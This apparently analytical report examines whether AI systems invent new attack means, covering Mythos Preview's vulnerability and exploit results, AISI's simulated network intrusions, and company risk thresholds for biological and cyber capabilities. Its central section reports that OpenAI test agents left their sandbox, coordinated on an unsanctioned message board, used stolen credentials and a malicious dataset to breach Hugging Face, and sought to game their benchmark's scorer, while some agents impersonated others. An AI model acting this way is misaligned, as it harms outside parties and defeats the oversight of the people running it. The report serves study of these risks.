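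Cost gives some idea of how much searching it takes to find a flaw. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Carlini and colleagues think the main lesson is that a model can examine every important file, including those that people skip because they assume somebody else has checked them. Mathematicians credited similar patience for some of OpenAI's proofs.

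### Whether earlier and smaller models could have found them

Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models. One of his readers replied that he could not know this without the data he accused Anthropic of withholding. Two companies, both with products to sell, have tested his claim on the published examples.

Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, which has used a range of models to find flaws since mid-2025 and had reported 15 in OpenSSL before Anthropic's announcement. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he showed the functions that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, with some added context, to eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens.

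Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, describes a harder test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file that contained each flaw and asked them to find it, eight times per model. The five included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the strongest widely available Anthropic and OpenAI models it tried.

| Test | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort: only the relevant function, eight models | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 explained it fully |
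| Semgrep: the whole file, 40 attempts by five models | Main finding in 2 attempts | Main finding in 1 attempt, partly explained |

The results are consistent if finding the flawed code and recognising the flaw are treated as separate tasks. When Semgrep narrowed the text to the relevant function, all three flagship models in its test identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw. Most of the difficulty lay in choosing where to look among thousands of mostly sound lines. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, points out that people often cited Fort's test as evidence for much more than he claimed. Fort himself says the test does not show open models finding and exploiting a flaw from start to finish.

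A follow-up test weakened Fort's evidence further. He showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. Only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three reported a vulnerability every time. A model that calls most code vulnerable will score well on a test that contains only vulnerable code. Fort concedes that his wording probably encouraged the false reports, and he concludes that the system around the model must filter them out.

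The gap between Mythos Preview and its predecessors is larger for exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla had already patched. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic says that it did not train the model specifically for this and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic say they were most worried by the model's ability to turn separate flaws into building blocks and combine them into a complete attack, which is a form of recombination.

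### A simulated attack of 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured this ability to combine steps. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes familiar kinds of steps, including stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out what a program does from its compiled form. The agent has Kali Linux, a standard collection of security tools.

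AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's first simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

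A long chain turns small gains in reliability into large gains in completed attacks. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps with probability

P = p³²

A 30% completion rate then requires p to be about 0.963, and a 60% rate about 0.984, so an improvement of two percentage points per step would double the number of completed attacks. In the real test, steps differ in difficulty and an agent can try again, but the calculation suggests why models that perform similarly on short tasks can differ on long ones. According to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges, about the same as its rivals.

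AISI's simulated network has no defenders and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. Real companies, such as those that agents attacked while being tested in 2026, may notice and respond. The test is also poorly suited to finding a new class of flaw, because AISI designed the route through the network and scores progress along it. An agent that invented an unfamiliar kind of attack would get no extra credit.

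### Whether any case contains a new class

| Case | Known tool | New flaw | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Most of the campaign | Possibly; Anthropic does not say | None reported |
| Mythos Preview's finds | Used to run and check programs | Nearly all the flaws Anthropic describes | None clearly shown |
| AISI's simulated attack | Most of the steps | Not what the test measures | Not what the test measures |

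The closest claim to invention concerns Mythos Preview's exploit for the FreeBSD flaw. The flaw left too little room for the intended attack, and the model found a way around the limit. Fort calls this step "genuinely creative". He gave the cheaper models the same problem, and none found that solution, though several proposed others that he did not test. Carlini and colleagues, who had more reason to praise the exploit, call it "rather standard" apart from a few difficulties over size. Attackers have long delivered attacks in stages to get around such limits, so the step seems to be a clever use of an old idea, though it was probably new to the FreeBSD developers.

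Anthropic's search could have missed a new class of flaw. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors because these are easy to verify and the team knew them well, but a tool that reports misuse of memory will not detect other kinds of flaw. The researchers also found logic flaws, in which a program does something its rules forbid without visibly malfunctioning, and they say these are much harder to confirm. Cataloguing could also hide a new class. Logic flaws are an established but broad category, and a reviewer who must choose an entry from a catalogue may file something unfamiliar under the nearest heading. Researchers may recognise a new class only after several flaws turn out to share a pattern.

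The other gap is secrecy. In April Anthropic could discuss fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, because the rest had no patch, and it left out the exploits it considered most sophisticated. For some of the withheld material it published a hash, a short code calculated from a document that makes any later change detectable. Once a flaw is patched, Anthropic can release the report, and anyone can check that it existed in April. A researcher in Mestre's position could also publish a hash to prove that a draft existed by a given date. A hash doesn't prove that the model found the flaw without help or that nobody else found it first, but the released reports would let outsiders judge for themselves which classes the flaws belong to.

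## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents under test

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that researchers share. No person had told them to attack the company, whereas in the espionage campaign of 2025, people chose the targets and approved each stage. The agents used mostly familiar methods, but the test's designers had not expected them to act this way.

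OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, 2026. On the same day METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

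### The test and the message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent succeeds by retrieving a secret code called a flag. The instructions allowed it to use only the weakness named in the task. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the most the models could do.

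Many of the tasks probably had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that nobody could exploit 30 to 40% of the programs through the intended weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On July 8 an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a shared internal service. Other agents found it and replied, and 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By July 13 roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

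The agents also got out of their test environment and reached the internet. On July 10 one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally made public. The next day agents used a malicious dataset to get into the company's systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets.

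### What the agents were after

Hugging Face, which could see only what the agents did on its systems, concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and they concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

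Within hours of the first message on the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, or the scorer's code, that would show how to get such a flag accepted.

The investigators had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several:

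| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore without a definite plan | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, and the second has better evidence. To an outside observer, a search for answers would look much the same as a search for the scorer's code.

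The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed with what they had found on the first night. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the attack did not improve their scores. The agents were looking for loopholes, as research agents had done on other benchmarks, but this time they harmed an outside company.

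In July, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone corroborated it. Wijk and colleagues have since corroborated what it said about the agents' behaviour, but not what it said about OpenAI's response. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could examine and could redact what they published. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so their account may make the agents seem better organised and better intentioned than they were.

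### Three questions about each means

It helps to ask whether people had already documented each means the agents used, whether the test's designers foresaw it, and whether Hugging Face had a defence against it.

| Means | Documented? | Foreseen by the test's designers? | Defence at Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Yes, though some of the flaws were new | As a general risk, but not against an outside company | Partial: it detected the attack and cut it off after about two and a half days |
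| Shared message board | Yes | No, though some staff had seen one in May | None possible, since the board was on OpenAI's systems |
| Division of labour | Yes | Only among agents working together on one task | None specific to it |

The agents used exposed credentials and a malicious file, and moved gradually from one system to the next. SANS called the techniques mundane. The agents also exploited unreported flaws in Hugging Face's software, but at least one belonged to a recorded class, template injection, in which a program executes text that it should treat as data. By the measure used for Claude's cyberattacks, the agents used known tools and new flaws, with no clear case of a new class. OpenAI had reason to stress how unusual the events were, but it concedes that such groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

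Familiar methods are easier to defend against only if the defence is in place and someone acts on it in time. Elastic, which sells security software, says its existing rules watch for the types of behaviour in this attack, but that does not show that they would have stopped it. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion only after the agents had spent about two and a half days in its network. The attack took place over a weekend, which may have slowed the response. The company has since closed the route the agents used and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

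Many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, so the incident does not show how well its defences would have held against all 700.

For the message board, the question of foresight has a complicated answer. Leaving a note where others will find it is a very old way to communicate, but OpenAI had not designed its tests with agents in mind that would do so. Its own staff, however, had seen signs of it for weeks:

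| Date in 2026 | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| May 13 | Another agent guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and searched there with a stranger's exposed credentials. |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | Security staff linked unusual activity to an ExploitGym run and a message board. The staff on call advised that the run need not stop. |
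| July 5–6 | After an outage, engineers rebuilt the shared service, which erased the board. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. |
| July 8 | Agents set up new message boards. |

By July, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate without permission and had records of one looking for help on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. The people who decide whether a test goes ahead may not foresee a means that colleagues elsewhere in the company already know about.

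The board also returned quickly, and the agent that started the main board on July 8 did not know of any earlier boards. When several agents arrive at the same behaviour separately, designers can expect it to recur, even if they cannot predict its exact form.

OpenAI had more reason to expect division of labour, because it trains its models to split a task among several agents through an official tool. It did not expect agents with different tasks to organise themselves through an unofficial channel. Hugging Face could see the many resulting actions, but not the messages that assigned them.

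### Whether the target, the scale or the coordination was new

The attack as a whole might be new even if each step was old. The motive resembles that of a student who breaks into a school office to find out how an exam will be marked. That makes the choice of target less odd, although Hugging Face was not running the test, and neither it nor ExploitGym's maintainers had any part in how OpenAI ran it. Security teams usually plan for attackers who want money, secrets or disruption, and few would have considered a program trying to pass a test. But Hugging Face did not need to know who might use the flaws, or why, in order to close them. The target was less surprising for OpenAI, because an agent had searched the same site in May.

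The number of separate agents that pursued one project without a person directing them is a stronger candidate for novelty. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Their speed was less unusual. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from a period of roughly 108 hours, an average of fewer than three a minute. The 2025 espionage campaign was far faster at its peak, with several requests a second, although the agents in the Hugging Face attack were not equally active throughout.

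Those agents developed working arrangements as they went. One that had inherited notes from the board's founder handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of them. Agents marked shared equipment with an owner and called for a "hold" or a "veto" before risky steps. When the main listing became crowded, an agent proposed separate mailboxes, which another had tried without success about five hours earlier. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them.

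All of these practices have human precedents, and people have written extensively about mailboxes, vetoes and digital signatures. The agents recombined them in a setting where nobody had told them to cooperate. They often cooperated badly. One announced a risky step and gave the other agents about 40 seconds to object, and others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

Still, Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some of this depended on several agents agreeing to risk their own chance of passing in experiments that would send information about the scorer back to the rest. An agent normally cannot see how the scorer responds, because its run ends when it submits its answer. OpenAI cites this pooling of work as a reason the agents achieved more together than separately.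 If the two accounts are right, the coordination produced a capability that a test of single agents would have missed, although no part of it was new to humanity.

The coordination also spread behaviour that individual agents had questioned. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

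### Where the idea of cooperating came from

The sceptics' usual explanation, that agents reproduce what people wrote, explains only part of this case. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one run. The company thinks the model first generalised this behaviour from training with the official collaboration tool, and that rewards then reinforced it. It also says the model trained while an unintended message board existed.

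So the model may have learned to look for other agents from its own successes in training, as well as from human text. If so, neither training text nor a search during the task would fully explain the means it used. This explanation comes from OpenAI's own review, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

The later steps are easier to trace than the origin of a proof or of Claude's enzyme discovery, because the agents wrote to one another. On July 9, for example, the board's founder, which had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, asked whether anyone could get access. The agent that found Hugging Face credentials a day later was following up on that request.

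### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute recorded similar behaviour on a smaller scale, also in July 2026. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, and some of these actions involved fake identities.

People have documented impersonation for as long as they have documented fraud, so it was not a new means. It is less clear whether the Institute foresaw it. Its staff needed a rule about what the task allowed before they could count an action as unsanctioned, but a general rule could cover fake identities even if nobody had thought of them. An office that confirms a stranger's identity through a separate channel has a defence against impersonation, but a website that accepts any name does not.

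The Hugging Face agents were more restrained in at least one respect. One of them gained access to someone's e-mail credentials and asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, the manipulation of people instead of machines, and the first agent dropped the plan. However, an agent also used a stranger's account to request access to a dataset.

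Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of the Institute's runs, and if the runs were independent, a true rate between roughly 4% and 14% would fit the data. The rate is harder to measure in the Hugging Face incident. The 1,200 agents that joined the message board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part. Agents already looking for ways to cheat were more likely to find the board, which partly explains the high share. Even so, a low rate among separate runs could be a poor guide to what happens when agents can recruit one another.

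### How the companies explained their failure to foresee the attack

OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. It admits that with hindsight some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The events of May and June support Axios' account, because OpenAI had already seen most of these factors, even if the combination may have been rare.

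OpenAI also says it had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all its internal tests. Its systems for monitoring models' reasoning for signs of trouble covered many of its training runs but not these evaluations. The company says the current version of those systems would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the systems' ability to recognise this type of behaviour after studying the incident. OpenAI also reports that, in its own preliminary experiments, agents given the instructions and surrounding software of its public products were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

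Hugging Face wrote on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible, that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that it had surprised her. Both reactions make sense, because people had predicted attacks by autonomous agents only in general terms. Hugging Face would not have known from such a broad forecast which route to close, and OpenAI would not have known to watch for notes between agents.

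Hugging Face admitted it had not anticipated that the safety filters on leading commercial models would block its attempts to analyse the attack. The filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it.

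## Risk thresholds that treat known and novel weapons differently

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules that base a model's protections on what it can do. In biology, both companies set one threshold for models that help people make known weapons and a higher one for models that help people make new ones. OpenAI also mentions novelty in its highest level for cybersecurity. The rules show how the two companies weigh the difference between known and novel means, and how they judge which threshold a model has reached.

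### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026 has separate thresholds for "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production. Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

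A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to "novel development" of such weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team could then do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it, without "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists". Footnotes give a rough scale for these terms:

| Term in the CB-2 threshold | Anthropic's explanation |
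|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Well-resourced team | For example, millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Small number of specialists | For example, hundreds |
| What the team could do otherwise | For example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Neither the CB-2 threshold nor its footnotes define what makes a weapon novel. The test is whether a team using the model could do without a rare expert. A model could therefore reach CB-2 by helping a team combine documented parts in a new way, without contributing any new component, if combining them normally takes such an expert.

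Anthropic has changed the wording of its upper threshold several times. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programmes. Later the threshold described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. On May 26, 2026 Anthropic replaced that wording with a test of whether a model could substitute for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks "the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas says the company considers the change a clarification. But a model that could help an expert team a great deal without replacing such a specialist might have met the earlier wording and would fall short of the new one.

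The protections also differ. At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), controls on who may bypass them, and continual attempts to break them. At CB-2, it promises to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

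Anthropic recommends more than this for the industry as a whole. At the upper threshold, it says, even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to get past a model's restrictions reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen parameters. It thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these industry-wide recommendations on its own, so its recommendations tighten more between the two thresholds than its own commitments do.

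### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. When a model reaches High, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At Critical, it must also have them while the model is still in development.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives "meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors to create known severe threats" | Helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the full engineering cycle without people |
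| Cybersecurity | Automates cyber work | Finds unknown flaws and builds working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without people, or carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a broad goal |

The biology definitions come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the Critical definition for cybersecurity comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A hardened target is a system with extra defences against attack. The High level in cybersecurity is less precise. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it vague and objects that a model could greatly help human attackers before it automates their work.

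In both fields, a model can reach Critical either by doing something OpenAI calls novel or by doing known kinds of work with nobody guiding it. OpenAI therefore treats novelty and autonomy as separate sources of severe risk.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists five criteria for the risks the company tracks, and one is that the risk be "net new". The weapon itself need not be new, because the High level in biology concerns known threats. The risk is new if a model helps someone make a known weapon that they could not make before.

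These definitions may change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Astra system card of September 3 used the same definition of Critical in cybersecurity as OpenAI's August 7 announcement, so the company judged Astra by the existing definition.

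### How the companies place a model in biology

*CB Threat Models*, an independent digest of Anthropic's assessments, reports that the company judged Claude Mythos Preview likely to have crossed the CB-1 threshold, partly because the model gives specific, actionable information that saves even experts a lot of time. This evidence is indirect because CB-1 concerns people with basic training, who may not recognise a wrong answer that an expert could.

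According to gentic.news, Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and introduced protections for both. An August report kept the same position on CB-2. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low but stressed substantial uncertainty about novel ones.

The August report also disclosed a failure in the existing protections. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. According to Webull, Anthropic found no evidence of misuse and fixed the fault, but acknowledged that similar gaps could exist elsewhere.

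OpenAI publishes more of its test results. For the High level, it uses questions about laboratory work and compares the model's score with a strong expert's. For the Critical level, it asks the model to predict the results of experiments, most of them unpublished. The company calls each cut-off an "indicative threshold".

| Level | Task | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Troubleshoot virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
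| High | Correct errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| High | Answer questions that need hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| High | Correct errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| Critical | Predict which versions of a gene-delivery virus assemble well | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Critical | Predict how mutations affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
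| Critical | Predict how well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The figures in brackets count refusals as correct, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. With that adjustment, Astra passed three of the four High tests. It passed none of the Critical tests, even in a version OpenAI had trained not to refuse. OpenAI therefore rated it High in biology as a precaution, but said that laboratory studies with people might eventually change that conclusion.

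OpenAI was unsure whether the model had reached the lower level, so it assumed that it had. At the upper level, a model has to score well before anyone treats it as Critical, and good tests are scarce. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement make a "not crossed" judgement more likely, and proposes intermediate warning levels to correct this. Three of the four Critical tests were new, and OpenAI set all the cut-offs provisionally after consulting experts.

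The tests also cover only part of what the Critical level describes. OpenAI names "creative ideation and novel pathogen design" among the bottlenecks, but each test requires predictions about existing experiments. For the protein test, OpenAI reasons that a model that struggles with a narrow prediction task probably cannot manage open-ended design. That is plausible, but design also depends on experiments, which a team with a laboratory could use to correct many of the model's wrong predictions.

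Outside testers reported more mixed results. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reported that Astra's scores on virology questions were the highest it had seen. The two versions of Astra it tested were the first models to produce usable protein designs within the limits of its design task. In another test, the version that does not refuse requests reproduced biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of their published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reproducing published models involves known methods, while protein design is closer to the ability that the Critical level describes.

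### Whether novelty made Astra Critical in cybersecurity

On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and on September 1 it concluded that the model had. OpenAI did not say in *Path to Astra* (2026) which of the two conditions Astra met, but its explanation closely follows the first. It says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI does not mention novel strategies as a reason.

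The evidence also fits the first condition. OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. They could supervise for safety and check results but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user account to control of the operating system within 12 hours.

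A benchmark of recorded flaws gave weaker evidence. Astra scored 100% on it, but OpenAI thinks memorization may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one recorded in 2024, and used that to complete the attack. This is a clear case of retrieval, because the model named the source. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws.

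Astra's results show new flaws. OpenAI reports no new class of flaw or kind of attack, although it has withheld details of the exploits to protect unpatched systems. Novelty therefore played a limited part in the finding, which required flaws unknown to the software's makers but not unprecedented methods.

It is less clear how well Astra meets the first condition. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own experts saw a successful attack on a browser with its normal protections. Irregular and OpenAI may have used different standards for "hardened", a term the Critical definition leaves open. The public evidence for "many"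 systems is also limited, since OpenAI doesn't say which products its expert-led tests involved, or how many.

### What happened when novices tried laboratory work

Test scores measure a model's knowledge, but CB-1 and OpenAI's High level in biology depend on what people can do with the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

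The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, including Google and YouTube, but no language models. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

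The main measure was whether someone completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This one-person difference, in the unexpected direction, could easily be due to chance. So few people completed the tasks that the comparison could not have detected a modest effect.

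Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they added after the trial. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range is compatible with no benefit, or even a slight disadvantage, but makes a large benefit unlikely. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

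More detailed results support the same conclusion. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

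The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Still, nobody can convert Astra's higher scores into an uplift figure, because the trial's models did well on biology benchmarks but had small effects in the laboratory. The trial also provides no evidence about CB-2 or Critical ability in biology, since no participant was an expert and nobody tried to design anything new.

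### The objection that known methods are already online

A critic of the lower thresholds can argue that a model adds little danger if it only repeats what anyone could find. The sceptical account of language models strengthens this objection, because if a model's knowledge comes from public text, a determined person could have read that text directly. A paper on filtering hazardous biology from training data makes the related point that an agent with web search gives a person limited extra help.

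Uplift turns the objection into a testable claim. Suppose N people try to make a known weapon, each with probability p of success using the internet alone, and a model multiplies that probability by u. The number of additional successes is then

extra successes = N × p × (u − 1)

The objection amounts to claiming that u is 1. If 1,000 people tried and each had a 1% chance, ten would succeed without a model. An uplift of 1.4 would add four, and 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, would add about sixteen. These values of N and p are invented, and the trial's estimate applies to a single task, not a whole weapon, but the example shows why a modest multiplier can matter when many people have access. Anthropic gave a similar reason in May 2025, explaining that the threat behind its lower threshold involved large numbers of users with access to unguarded models.

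The trial shows that public information is not enough for most beginners. In the internet group, 71 of 76 people did not complete the core tasks, although they had eight weeks to search and watch videos. They probably lacked practical skill, time, or the ability to tell which advice applied. A model might make up for some of this by answering questions about a failed experiment, which a search engine does less directly.

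Models can also help with problems whose solutions are not online. One of OpenAI's High tests uses protocols that scientists transcribed from their own work, often after changing published steps. Astra scored 48.4% unadjusted, above a strong human expert's 36.4%, so it cannot have been looking up the answers. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* uses examples of models' guidance on recovering viruses to argue that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. But its examples concern the quality of instructions, while the trial tested whether people could carry them out.

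The objection is therefore wrong as a general principle, because a method can be public but still out of reach for most people. It was close, though, as an estimate of how much models helped beginners in mid-2025. Hong and colleagues could not rule out zero uplift, and their best estimate was small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identifies a related weakness in OpenAI's rule, which does not make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Without a specified percentage, the same trial result could support either side.

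### What the two tiers imply

Both companies treat help with known weapons as severe enough to require strong protections. A model can trigger CB-1 or the High level in biology without inventing anything, so even if language models only recombine known human means, that is no reason to relax those rules.

The step to the upper tier does not isolate the effect of novelty, because the user changes along with the weapon:

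| Who uses the model | Known weapon | Novel weapon |
|---|---|---|
| A person with basic training | CB-1; High in biology | No separate threshold |
| An expert or well-resourced team | No separate threshold | CB-2; Critical in biology |

The empty cells may exist because expert teams need little help with a known weapon, and because a model that let beginners make new ones would almost certainly meet the existing thresholds. But with those cells empty, nobody can infer from these rules how much more dangerous a company thinks a weapon becomes just because it is new.

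Novelty does raise the worst case the rules must cover. Health authorities can stock vaccines and prepare tests for a known disease, but a new one could spread before either existed. Anthropic uses COVID-19, itself a new disease, as the benchmark for the scale of harm at CB-2, and its plan for that level includes advice on early detection and response.

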